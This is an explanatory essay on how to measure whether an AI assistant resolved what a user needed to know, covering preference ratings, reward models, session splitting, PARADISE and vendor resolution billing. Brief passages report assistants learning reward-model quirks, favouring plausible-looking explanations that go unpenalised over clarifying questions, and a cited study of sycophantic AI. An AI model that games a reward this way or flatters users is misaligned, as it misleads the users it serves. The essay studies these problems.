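# Measuring whether an AI assistant resolved what the user needed to know

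## How assistants are rated, and what the ratings leave out

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer messages in ordinary language. People often use one to find something out, such as why a spreadsheet formula fails or what a letter from the tax office means. Measuring resolution means determining whether they found it out.

The companies that train assistants already collect human judgements in bulk, but most of these are only about which of two replies to a single message is better. The preferred reply can still fail to answer the person's question.

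### A missed connection

A traveller in the European Union is making a journey on two trains. The first runs 20 minutes late, so she misses the second and will arrive 90 minutes later than planned. She describes this to an assistant and asks whether she can get her money back. The assistant replies that rail passengers in Europe have strong rights when trains run late, that refunds and compensation are both possible, and that she should keep her tickets. She asks how to claim, and the assistant lists the steps, from finding the form to noting down the arrival times. She writes that she still doesn't know whether anyone owes her anything for the second train. The assistant explains sympathetically that this depends on the conditions of carriage and tells her where railways usually print them, and she closes the window and phones the company.

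All three replies are fluent and, as far as they go, true. None of them asks which company ran the trains or what kind of ticket she has, and without those facts nobody could have answered her. Suppose she paid €40 for each leg. Under the European Union's *EU Regulation 2021/782* (2021), the answer then runs from nothing to €140:

- She bought both legs from a railway company in one purchase. The two tickets normally count as a through-ticket, and the company is liable for the missed connection. Since she will arrive more than an hour late, she can take back the cost of the part she has not travelled (and of the part she has, if the trip no longer serves its purpose). Or she can travel on at no extra cost and claim a quarter of the ticket price, €20.
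- A booking site combined the two tickets on its own initiative and sold them to her in one purchase. The site owes her the full €80 and another 75 per cent on top.
- The tickets state that they are separate contracts, and the seller told her so before she paid (the seller has to prove this). Neither rule applies. The first train was only 20 minutes late, the second ran on time, and the regulation probably gives her no claim at all.

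The unlucky version is realistic. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), tickets for journeys with several operators often don't qualify as through-tickets, even when the passenger buys them together on one platform. Some railways have voluntary agreements that let stranded passengers board the next train, so the operator matters too.

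The traveller's *information need* is what she is trying to find out or become able to do. She needs to know whether this journey entitles her to money, how much, and from whom, but her opening message expresses only part of that. Librarians face the same problem. In the 1960s, Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* drew on interviews with specialist librarians to describe four levels of need. The visceral need may be no more than a vague dissatisfaction. The conscious need is a rambling description in the person's head. The formalized need is a rational statement of the question. The compromised need is the question the librarian receives, which the inquirer has already recast to fit what the files seem likely to deliver. One inquirer at first wanted only to verify that a certain place existed, but turned out to want information on rat repellents. Taylor thought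 that the librarian's skill lay in working back from the compromised question towards the earlier levels, and that it was a mistake to treat an inquiry as a single event.

A *turn* is one user message and the assistant's reply, and a *conversation* is all the turns in one thread. The traveller's conversation has three turns and one need, but another user might raise four unrelated needs in one thread. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a monograph on systems of this kind, defines an information-seeking conversation by its goal of satisfying the information needs of one or more participants. *Conversational Search* (2020), the report of a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, allows for both needs that the user expresses and needs that the system elicits, though the traveller's assistant never elicited any.

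A *task* is all the activity that serves one information need. Hers includes the phone call, which isn't in any log of the conversation. *Resolution* means that the person has the information they needed. It is *reported* if the user says so and *verified* if somebody has checked it against the facts.

### What an annotator sees

A *preference rating* records which of two replies to the same conversation so far an annotator, usually a paid worker, judged better. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early paper from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers held the conversations themselves and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. The raters were therefore also the users, but they were chatting as paid work rather than because they needed help with a pressing problem.

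Later datasets have often separated the two. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 40,000 comparisons, released to the public by the chip company NVIDIA, were made. The team started with messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT and had two different models each reply to the last message in each conversation. Three to five annotators then read the conversation and both replies, marked one reply as slightly better, better or much better than the other, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could use a search engine but not a language model. For each comparison, the team averaged the three ratings that agreed most, or discarded the comparison if even those three differed widely. If any annotator marked a pair as having no valid reply, the team removed it from the dataset.

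This careful work makes the ratings more consistent, but it doesn't help annotators see what the user needed to know. One reason is that they don't see the original conversation. To keep ChatGPT's writing out of the data, Wang and colleagues had other models rewrite the assistant's earlier replies and showed annotators only the new versions, while leaving the user's later messages unchanged. If the traveller's thread went through this process, her complaint that she still didn't know would follow a reply she had never read, and annotators would lose much of what her complaint revealed about the original reply.

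Annotators also judged only the final reply. The guidelines told them that the conversation might continue and that a clarifying question is sometimes the best response. The form had a checkbox for replies that should have dealt with an ambiguity, but annotators were to tick it only where the omission made the reply confusing or misleading, and not where the reply followed a natural reading of the message. All three replies to the traveller follow a natural reading, so an annotator who has never seen her tickets has little reason to mark them down.

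Her question might never have been rated. Under the guidelines, annotators skipped requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, along with anything that needed knowledge from after July 2024. There are good reasons for both exclusions, but they leave fewer of the questions where a wrong or missing answer does the most harm.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a five-point scale that includes "about the same", and asks participants to pick the answer they would prefer to receive. Collectors usually ask for a preference only on the final prompt, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). When they ask for one at every turn, the conversation normally continues from the reply the annotator chose. *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, is an exception to the practice of rating a single reply, since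 its crowdworkers rate individual turns and then the conversation as a whole.

Lambert treats it as an open question whether the person who writes the prompts should also rate the replies. The worry is sycophancy, since people may reward an assistant for agreeing with them. Outside raters are harder to flatter, but they have to guess what the user needs. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and calls annotators' judgements static and context-free. That is a little harsh, since annotators often read the preceding messages, but they don't know the traveller's situation, including the two tickets in her hand.

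### From choices to scores

Annotators cannot rate every reply an assistant produces during training, so developers train a second model to stand in for them. A *reward model* is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a conversation and a reply into a single number. Write x for the conversation so far, y for a reply, and r(x, y) for the score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952:

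P(reply 1 preferred) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. If the two replies have equal scores, the result is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as reply 1's lead grows.

The traveller's third message could have two candidate replies. Reply 1 explains conditions of carriage, and Reply 2 asks who sold her the tickets and whether she bought them together. If a half-trained reward model scores them 2.0 and 1.0, the difference is 1. Sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that an annotator prefers Reply 1.

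Training compares that prediction with what the annotator did. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual choice. If the annotator picked the explanation, the loss is −ln(0.73), about 0.31, and training changes the scores only slightly. If the annotator picked the question, the loss is −ln(0.27), about 1.31, and the adjustment, which narrows the gap between the scores, is nearly three times as large. This repeats over thousands of comparisons. If annotators choose the explanation in four out of five pairs like this one, the best-fitting gap is ln(4), about 1.39, because sigmoid(1.39) is 0.8.

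The predicted preference between two replies depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of −8 and −9 give the same 73 per cent chance that raters prefer the first reply as scores of 2 and 1, so scores learned this way don't show whether either reply was adequate. The ratings themselves have the same limit. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. Developers also commonly reduce a graded scale to a win or loss before training, so information about how much better the chosen answer was tends to be lost.

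The conversation x ends with the user's latest message and y ends with the reply, so the formula also leaves out whatever she writes next and the phone call.

Developers use the finished reward model to train the assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The assistant generates several replies to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because optimizing too hard for the score teaches the assistant the reward model's quirks. A simpler use of the reward model is rejection sampling, in which developers keep the best-scoring replies and train the assistant to imitate them. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs themselves.

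In mathematics and programming, developers no longer rely only on preference ratings and increasingly reward answers that a program can check. Lambert describes this as the newest and fastest-moving part of the field. The traveller's question also has a right answer, but a program can't determine it without knowing what she bought. Preference pairs remain the standard training data for open questions like hers. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative, but still describes large sets of annotated pairs and the Bradley-Terry formula as the conventional method.

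If annotators do favour an explanation that looks complete over a short question, training will make the assistant more inclined to explain, and it can do so three times in a row. The score does not penalise the extra turns. Averaging the scores of the three replies the traveller received makes her conversation look like a success.

### Looking at the whole conversation

Evaluators can instead rate the whole conversation, as designers of spoken-dialogue systems did in the 1990s with a framework called PARADISE. Evaluators today use four kinds of evidence.

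- *Reported resolution* is the user's own answer when somebody asks whether she got what she needed.
- *Follow-up behaviour* is what she writes or does next, such as rephrasing the question, saying thanks or leaving.
- *Judged completion* is the verdict of a third party, human or language model, who reads the whole transcript.
- *Verified outcome* is a check against the facts, in this case whether the traveller ended up with the correct answer about her refund.

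These measures can give different results even in a case this small. The traveller would say no if asked whether she had learned what she needed to know, but she has already left. She stopped replying, but satisfied users do that too. A judge reading the transcript might notice that nobody asked about the ticket, or might like the three replies as much as an annotator would. Suppose instead that the assistant confidently tells her she will get her €80 back, and she thanks it and reports success. If her tickets were separate contracts, she will find out that the answer was wrong weeks later, when the railway rejects her claim. By then, every measure except the last will have counted her as a user the assistant helped.

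The practical questions are when these measures disagree with ratings of single replies and which to trust when they do.

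## Deciding what the need was and what counts as resolved

Before a team can measure how often an assistant resolves people's needs, it has to decide which stretch of activity to judge and what must be true by the end of it. In the traveller's case, one analyst might count three answered messages, while another reading the same transcript might count a single need that the assistant never met.

### Where one need ends and the next begins

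Search engine logs posed this problem long before assistants did. A log lists a user's queries and the time of each, but it doesn't mark where one need ends and the next begins. Analysts usually start a new *session* with the first query after 30 minutes without activity. *Beyond Clicks* (Hassan, Shi and colleagues, 2013), a Microsoft study of how people rephrase their searches, defines sessions this way.

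Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues (2014), in *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time*, trace the 30-minute rule to a 1995 study of web browsing, in which the average gap between a user's actions was 9.3 minutes. The 1995 researchers added one and a half standard deviations to get 25.5 minutes, which later work rounded up to 30. The calculation used only the timing of users' actions, not what they wanted to know.

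To find a better basis for the cut-off, Halfaker and colleagues plotted the gaps between actions on a logarithmic scale for web searches, Wikipedia edits, video games and other activities. In most of the data the gaps formed two clusters, typically around a minute and around a day, and the team set the cut-off where a gap was equally likely to belong to either. This gave 14 minutes for one video game, 115 for searches on AOL and 335 for questions on a programming forum. They recommend about an hour as a rule of thumb, but point out that their method finds stretches of continuous activity, which are not the same as tasks.

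If the traveller asks about her refund, queues at the ticket office for 45 minutes and then asks again, the 30-minute rule splits her one need into two sessions. The first looks successful because it ends without a follow-up question. If she instead asks for somewhere to eat near the station a minute after asking about the refund, the rule puts both needs in one session, and a good restaurant tip can make the whole session look successful.

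Timeouts often merge separate tasks into one session. Lucchese, Orlando and colleagues (2011), in *Identifying Task-based Sessions in Search Engine Query Logs*, cut an AOL log at gaps of 26 minutes and had people from their laboratory group the queries in each session by task. The 307 sessions held 554 tasks, and about 74 per cent of queries came from sessions with more than one task. The sample came from AOL's heaviest users, so ordinary users may mix their tasks less. Shortening the timeout from 26 minutes to five lowered the F-measure, which here scores the match with the human grouping from 0 to 1, from 0.65 to 0.28. No timeout can correctly group the queries of a user who switches back and forth between two tasks, because it can only cut the list into consecutive pieces.

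Their alternative compares the queries themselves. It links pairs of queries in a session that are similar in wording or in their relation to Wikipedia and Wiktionary entries, deletes the weak links, and treats each group that remains connected as a task. The method scored 0.81. A faster version grouped "cancun" with "hurricane wilma", which share no words, because Wikipedia connects the resort with the storm.

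The blog post *Finding task boundaries in search logs* (2008) describes similar work by Jones and Klinkner at Yahoo. They found that timeouts of any length identified task boundaries with at most 70 per cent precision. They did much better with a classifier trained on cues such as shared words, overlapping search results and common sequences of searches, like one for a New York hairdresser followed by one for a salon in Tribeca. A reader commented that search engines could offer a button for starting a new session.

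Chat assistants have that button, but a new thread doesn't reliably mean a new need. In interviews for *Conversations in Space* (2026), some people described working in one long thread, while others split a single task over several chats to keep it manageable. Nakamura and Eguchi (2026), in *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, gave a chatbot to 105 engineers building a network for a trade exhibition and decided that whole threads were the wrong unit. They had a language model start a new segment at each new topic unless the user referred back to earlier messages, which turned 815 threads into 1,267 segments. When an engineer asked how to configure one router and then why a connection was down on a different device, the model put the questions in separate segments.

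*TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing assistants' failures, uses more mechanical cues. A new question may open a segment, a clarification within 30 seconds stays with its parent question, and a drop in similarity between consecutive turns signals a change of topic. These cues could easily split the traveller's thread, because "how do I claim?" is a new question that serves the same need. Customer support has the opposite problem, because one message may contain two complaints. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) prompts a language model to list every concern separately, even when one message contains several.

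Time is still somewhat useful as an outer limit. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025) studied a WhatsApp chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone. WhatsApp has no button for starting a new conversation, so the study used a language model to decide whether each message continued the last thread, but always started a new thread after 48 hours. *Learning Recommendations from User Actions in the Item-poor Insurance Domain* (2022) sets the limit at ten days between visits to an insurance website, using much the same statistical method as Halfaker and colleagues. The limit should suit the subject, since people take longer to choose insurance than to plan a lesson, and a railway may take weeks to answer a claim.

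### Satisfaction, success, correctness and effort

Hassan and colleagues use "satisfied" and "successful" interchangeably, but they distinguish success with a query from success with a task. Someone planning a holiday who types "expedia" and reaches the travel site has searched successfully but may not have booked anything. Treating satisfaction and success as the same does little harm for a single search, but more aspects of a conversation can vary independently. *Satisfaction* is how the person feels about the exchange, *task success* is whether she got what she came for, *correctness* is whether what the assistant told her is true, and *effort* is the turns, time and repetition the exchange required of her.

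| What happens to the traveller | Satisfied? | Statements correct? | Need met? | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant wrongly promises her €80, and she thanks it | Yes | No | No | One turn |
| It asks about her tickets, then explains that nobody owes her anything | No | Yes | Yes | Two turns |
| It gives three true but general replies, and she phones the railway | No | Yes | No | Three turns and a call |
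| It asks nine questions one at a time, then tells her correctly that she can claim €20 | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Ten turns |

The second row is a problem for anyone who relies on ratings, because the assistant has done its job but she is annoyed with the railway, the regulation and possibly the assistant.

A user's last action can be just as hard to interpret. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show two customer-service dialogues from an online shop that both end with the customer asking for a human agent, yet one was rated satisfactory and the other unsatisfactory (*User Satisfaction Estimation with Sequential Dialogue Act Modeling in Goal-oriented Conversational Systems*). In the first, the customer had moved naturally from topic to topic, while in the second, the customer had kept repeating the same kinds of request. Deng and colleagues hold that satisfaction depends largely on whether the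 system met the user's needs. That is probably right, but the two dialogues show that how the conversation went also matters.

### Combining success and cost in PARADISE

*PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997), written at the telephone company AT&T, addresses this kind of trade-off by combining success and measures such as dialogue length in one score. Earlier researchers had compared two spoken train-timetable systems. System A checked each detail explicitly and succeeded more often, but its dialogues were about twice as long as System B's, and nobody could tell which difference mattered more.

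Evaluators first write the task down as a list of facts that user and system must exchange. For the timetable these are the departure city, the arrival city, the part of the day and the train's departure time. Testers then carry out set scenarios, and evaluators compare the facts exchanged by the end with an answer key. The measure of success is kappa:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of facts that match the key, and P(E) is the proportion that would match by chance. To estimate P(E), evaluators square each possible value's share of the key and add up the squares. Kappa is 1 when every fact matches and 0 when facts match only as often as they would by chance.

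Suppose 100 testers play the traveller with different tickets. The railway owes money in 50 cases, the booking site in 25 and nobody in the other 25, so P(E) is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. If 75 testers finish with the right answer, kappa is (0.75 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.6. An assistant that told everyone to claim from the railway would be right half the time but have a kappa of 0.2.

Costs are anything that evaluators want less of, such as the number of turns or the number of *repair utterances*, which go on sorting out misunderstandings. The overall score is

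Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

where the cᵢ are the costs, α and the wᵢ are weights, and N(x) = (x − mean) / standard deviation, which puts every measure on the same scale. The weights come from a linear regression on a satisfaction survey. They are the numbers that best predict, from success and costs, how satisfied the testers said they were.

Walker and colleagues illustrate this with 16 invented users, eight for each system. System A's users have a higher average kappa than System B's, 0.83 against 0.66, but they need an average of 27 repair utterances against 10, and their satisfaction averages 2 against 3.5. In the regression, success has a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. System B scores higher overall, 0.44 against −0.44, though with so few users the difference is not statistically significant.

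Two of the 16 show what the score rewards. One of System A's users gets every fact right after 30 repair utterances and gives a satisfaction rating of 1. One of System B's users has a kappa of only 0.46 with 18 repair utterances, and gives a 2. Across all 16, kappa has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.35, and repairs have a mean of 18.5 and a standard deviation of 12.3. The scores are therefore:

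- Everything right, many repairs: 0.40 × 0.727 − 0.78 × 0.933 ≈ −0.44
- Partly right, fewer repairs: 0.40 × (−0.824) − 0.78 × (−0.043) ≈ −0.30

The user who left with some wrong information has the better score. This is consistent with the method, because the weights come from satisfaction and that user was more satisfied. The regression supports the claim that, among these users, repairs went with dissatisfaction more strongly than errors did, but not that repairs matter twice as much as getting the right train. Users who were misinformed but are satisfied when they fill in the survey will lower the weight on success further.

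The weights also need careful interpretation. The number of utterances dropped out of the example because it was so closely correlated with the number of repairs (0.91), so its absence doesn't show that users don't mind long dialogues. Once the weights are known, evaluators can predict satisfaction without running more surveys, but Walker and colleagues warn against applying the weights to other systems or tasks. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that when this was tested, results were much better for one system than for another, and the framework could not distinguish between groups of users.

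Calculating kappa requires an answer key, so it works for testers following set scenarios but not for live users. Kappa also treats all correct answers alike, so a slow local train counts as much as an express. Even so, success and costs are worth measuring separately, and a team interested in resolution can report kappa and the costs without combining them.

### When the customer just leaves

Some companies that sell customer-service assistants charge by the resolution, so they have to define what counts as one. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its assistant, Fin. In *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom's published rules, Sher describes two ways for a conversation to qualify after Fin's last answer. In a *confirmed resolution*, the customer "confirms the answer was satisfactory", for instance by writing "Ok thanks". In an *assumed resolution*, the customer "exits the conversation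 without requesting further assistance".

The traveller closed the window after the assistant explained the conditions of carriage. Under these rules, that is an assumed resolution, and the railway would pay for it. Sher acknowledges that a frustrated customer who leaves still counts as a resolution, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands over to a person. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, but not if they phone instead.

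If Fin's last message is a clarifying question and the customer never replies, Intercom charges nothing. This protects buyers from paying for an unfinished exchange. But the traveller most needed a question about her tickets, and Intercom earns nothing if she leaves after that question, while it earns 99 cents for the general explanation. Anyone tuning an assistant to raise this count would therefore have a reason to prefer explanations, and a reward model might also score them higher.

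Confirmation is weaker evidence of resolution than it sounds. In the Intercom forum post *Is there a way to make FIN AI to not abruptly close*, aestandante complained that customers who replied "ok" or "got it" often weren't finished. Intercom's support staff answered that Fin can treat such a reply as a confirmed resolution and close the conversation. Few customers confirm anything at all. In another forum post, *How do you improve your confirmed resolution rate?* (2024), one business reported a confirmed rate of 6 to 7 per cent and an assumed rate of nearly 60. The writer guessed that at least a third of the assumed resolutions were correct answers. If a third were, about 27 per cent of conversations would be resolved, compared with a headline figure of about 66. These are one customer's rough numbers, but most of the headline figure comes from conversations in which the customer never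 confirmed a resolution.

Other providers define resolution differently. SparrowDesk requires 24 hours without further messages for both kinds of resolution. Zendesk documents a scheme that labels dropped-off conversations "Undefined" and separates "Informed", for customers who received instructions or guidance, from "Resolved". The same assistant could therefore have very different resolution rates at different companies. Treating every silent customer as a failure would also be wrong, since some people leave because they have their answer, so the accurate label is "unknown" until there is other evidence.

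### Needs without a clear finish

Some conversations contain no need that anyone could resolve. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had a language model label whether the assistant completed the user's task in logs from Microsoft's Copilot and from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. To check the labels, they both sorted 300 WildChat conversations into completed, partially completed and not completed, skipping those not in English. They agreed on only 62 per cent, with a kappa of 0.25. In just over half of their disagreements, one had chosen "completed" and the other "not completed", mostly for conversations with no concrete task, such as a user writing "Hi" and the assistant asking what it could do. They now treat the label as a rough sign of whether the user had a concrete task. A resolution rate based on such a label would rise when users made clearer requests,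 even if the assistant hadn't changed.

Open-ended learning has no fixed end point. Someone curious about the history of railways may be satisfied after one answer or twenty. In creative work, only the writer can say when the piece is finished, and a fourth rewrite of a poem may mean that the assistant is failing or that the writer is enjoying the process. These cases are common. In the part of WildChat that Hicke and Tomlinson analysed, the share of conversations about generating or editing text rose from 23 to 55 per cent. An evaluator can check the stated requirements, such as length or format, but has to ask the user about the rest.

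Needs also change during a conversation, as they did for Taylor's inquirer, who started with a place name and ended with rat repellents. The traveller might ask for a refund, learn that she can travel on at no extra cost, and decide that she wants the next train instead. Evaluators who judged only against her first message would fail a conversation that served her well. But if they redefined the need to match whatever the assistant provided, every conversation would succeed. It seems safest to accept a change of need only where the user's messages show one.

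With companionship, the result depends on when it is measured. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long experiment with AI that either sought or avoided a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking version lifted people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points more during a conversation. The lift shrank over repeated sessions, and the researchers found no benefit to long-term wellbeing. Neither the short-term lift nor the lack of long-term benefit can sensibly be labelled "resolved".

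Personal advice does address a need, but its quality may take weeks or years to show. People do act on it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which participants reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people spent three weeks either discussing personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI or using no AI. The sycophantic group's preference for asking friends and family over an AI was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. Feeling understood and finding the conversations helpful explained much of the difference. Users could sincerely report that each conversation had helped, but those reports wouldn't show the change in whom they preferred to ask.

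### A definition to work from

A team could write its definition down like this:

An assistant has resolved a need when the conversation has given the person information that answers it, is correct for their circumstances and is enough to act on.

- **Need.** State it in one sentence, using everything the user wrote. If the user's messages show that it changed, use the later version. If there was no definite need, leave the conversation out of the resolution rate and report how many you left out.
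- **Unit.** Group messages by need, even across threads and visits, within a time limit that suits the subject. Judge two needs in one message separately.
- **Label.** Choose resolved, partly resolved, unresolved or unknown. Silence alone means unknown. If the person got the answer somewhere else, the assistant didn't resolve the need.
- **Evidence.** Record whether the label rests on the user's report, a reader's judgement or a check against the facts. If the outcome will take weeks to appear, set a date for checking it.
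- **Satisfaction and effort.** Record both, but don't let either change the label.

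## Asking people to rate single replies and whole conversations

The most direct way to find out whether the traveller learned what she needed to know is to ask her. An evaluator can ask after every reply or once at the end, or show people two whole conversations and ask which went better. The rater can be the traveller herself or someone who only reads the transcript. These choices affect the result, sometimes enough to change which assistant looks better.

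### Five ways of comparing chatbots

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tried five human evaluation methods on the same chatbots. The main chatbot was BlenderBot, a model with 2.7 billion parameters built for open-ended chat. They compared it with three related models: the same model without its minimum reply length of 20 tokens (words or parts of words), a version of similar size trained on Reddit posts but not on conversations, and a version with 90 million parameters.

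In most of the methods, a crowdworker played a character described in two sentences, opened with "Hi!" and exchanged six messages each way with a bot. The methods differed in what the worker then judged:

- *Pairwise, each turn.* After every message, the worker saw one reply from each of two bots and chose the better. The conversation continued from the chosen reply.
- *Pairwise, whole conversations.* A worker read two finished conversations and chose which speaker they would rather talk to at length.
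- *Pairwise, self-chats.* The same, except that each finished conversation was between a bot and a copy of itself.
- *Single bot, each turn.* The worker talked to one bot and marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting.
- *Single bot, at the end.* The same worker then rated the bot from 1 to 5.

Smith and colleagues expected BlenderBot to beat all three relatives, so they took a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method. These are its win rates, in per cent, when the question was about preference:

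| Method | Against the version with no minimum length | Against the smaller version | Against the Reddit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, each turn | 74 | 49 | 93 |
| Pairwise, whole conversations | 77 | 56 | 70 |
| Pairwise, self-chats | 82 | 55 | 66 |
| Single bot, each turn | 55 | 59 | 64 |
| Single bot, at the end | 58 | 60 | 71 |

No method was best for all three pairs. Choosing between replies during the conversation was by far the best way to pick out the Reddit version, probably because its replies often made little sense in context and workers could see a sensible alternative beside them. People who read the finished transcripts noticed this less. Differences in length were obvious when workers compared two bots side by side, but barely noticeable when they saw one bot at a time. All five methods were poor at picking out the smaller version, and the turn-by-turn choice did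 no better than chance. Smith and colleagues offer these explanations as hypotheses, since three pairs of bots are too few to establish a rule. They also combined turn-by-turn and self-chat ratings into one measure, which gave 80, 54 and 69 per cent. This was a reasonable compromise, but never the best result.

The 93 per cent is partly a result of how Smith and colleagues counted. They left out the first turn, which was mostly greetings, and gave each conversation to the bot that won more of the remaining turns. If they had simply counted the turns, the same choices would have given 82 per cent. Greetings matter because the large model did very badly against the small one on the first turn, apparently because it was less likely to say hello.

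The single-bot scores also varied a lot from day to day, probably because different workers were available, so Smith and colleagues ran all four bots at the same time. If a team rated its old assistant in March and its new one in June, a difference in scores could come from a change in raters rather than in the assistant.

A high win rate shows that an evaluation method is good only if the evaluator already knows which bot is better. In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption and also questioned forcing workers to choose one of two replies. One of their designs let workers accept both replies, one or neither. In one version, a worker who accepted neither wrote a better reply, which the conversation then used. They calculated that detecting a difference of ten percentage points takes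 196 turns with a forced choice and 667 with the freer one. But a forced choice produces a winner even when both replies are bad, and it can exaggerate the gap between two similar bots. The extra turns are probably worth collecting when measuring resolution, because "neither" is the right answer when two fluent replies both fail to ask a traveller about her tickets.

Comparing whole conversations has the same weakness. For *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), paid annotators compared conversations with Meta's Llama 2 models and with ChatGPT on a scale from 1 (Llama much better) to 7 (ChatGPT much better). At least three people judged each of 2,081 multi-turn pairs, and the study averaged their scores. An average of 4 could mean that both assistants met the user's need or that neither did.

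None of Smith's crowdworkers needed to find anything out, so their preferences aren't evidence about resolution. The results do suggest that rating single replies suits faults that are obvious when they appear, such as a nonsensical reply, while rating whole conversations suits problems like the traveller's, where three acceptable replies together don't tell her what she needs to know.

### The user and the outside reader

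Third-party annotators, who read transcripts of conversations they took no part in, are much easier to recruit than users. Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, tested whether their ratings can replace users' ratings. Over 45 days, 51 students and staff at a university asked their own questions in a chat window. Existing systems weren't good enough to answer, so 25 other people played the system, looking things up and writing the replies. This produced 1,131 usable conversations. After each conversation, the user rated every turn and then the whole conversation from 0 to 4. Groups of three annotators later read the transcripts and rated them as if they were the user.

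When all three annotators gave a conversation the same grade, the user had given that grade 62 per cent of the time. Many of the mismatches were between "satisfied" and "highly satisfied", and merging those two grades raised the figure to 91 per cent. Disagreements among annotators are usually settled by majority vote, which discards the dissenter's grade. With the top two grades merged, the user agreed with the majority in 68 per cent of these disagreements, with the lone dissenter in 22 per cent and with no annotator in the rest. When Chu and colleagues reduced the scale to satisfied or not, the dissenter matched the user 36 per cent of the time.

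Discussion brought the annotators' ratings only slightly closer to the user's. The annotators reviewed their disputed ratings, saw each other's and finally met to discuss them. Their agreement with each other on whole conversations, measured by a version of kappa for several raters and with the top grades merged, rose from 0.12 to 0.99. Their agreement with the user rose from 62 per cent to at most 66 per cent (apparently counting only the disputed conversations). High agreement among annotators therefore shows that they apply the same standard, which may not be the user's.

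Chu and colleagues then examined 33 conversations where the two ratings were at least two grades apart. In 29 of them, the user gave the lower rating. Eight of those users thought the replies were too short to be useful, and three thought they were too long. Others complained that answers were slow, one-sided, aggressive or outdated, and one complained that the assistant hadn't asked a clarifying question, which was also the traveller's problem. Eight gave no reason. An outside reader can't easily tell that a reply felt slow, and may not know that an answer leaves out the one detail the user wanted.

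Other studies also find that outside raters and participants judge conversations differently, though most concern chat rather than information needs. Liu and colleagues had experts re-rate 60 of their conversations and found only moderate agreement with the participants, between 0.44 and 0.51. *Online vs Offline* (2024) concludes that third-party ratings of empathetic chatbots don't mirror users' experience, and recommends giving priority to users' own ratings where quality is subjective. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), annotators labelled the emotions in posts that the writers had already labelled themselves. Kappa between annotators and writers ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion and the annotator. Outside readers also disagree with each other. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled every turn, and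 all five agreed on only about a quarter of them.

Recent evidence from people who use language-model assistants is scarcer. For *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recruited 115 users in China, many of them students, to plan meals, gifts, trips and courses of study with an assistant. The researchers supplied the background to each task, and participants followed their own preferences. Participants rated 8,060 replies across 1,833 conversations. The average rating was 4.23 out of 5, and 84 per cent of replies scored 4 or 5, which leaves few failures to study.

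The same study shows how much ratings depend on the rater. One simple predictor found a similar reply that the same user had rated in another task and copied the score. Its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.33, higher than those of any general-purpose language-model judge in the comparison. Part of an apparent difference between two assistants may therefore come from one having more generous raters. Having the same people rate both assistants, or assigning users at random, reduces this bias.

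The traveller can judge better than an outsider whether she has the information she was looking for. But users sometimes wrongly believe that an assistant has helped them, so an outsider who has the regulation can better judge whether the information is correct. An evaluator who can afford both raters should ask them these different questions rather than average their answers to the same one.

### Turning turn ratings into a conversation score

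Suppose a traveller rates each of the assistant's turns from 1 to 5 in two conversations, and an evaluator wants one score per conversation. In conversation A, the assistant starts with generalities, asks a clumsy question about her tickets, and then correctly tells her what she can claim. She rates the turns 2, 3 and 5. In conversation B, the assistant gives two clear and friendly explanations of passenger rights but can't answer her final question, which is what she is entitled to for this journey. She rates the turns 5, 5 and 2.

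| Rule | A (resolved) | B (unresolved) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.3 | 4.0 | B |
| Median | 3 | 5 | B |
| Lowest turn | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| First turn | 2 | 5 | B |
| Last turn | 5 | 2 | A |
| Mean weighted 1, 2, 3 towards the end | 3.8 | 3.5 | A |
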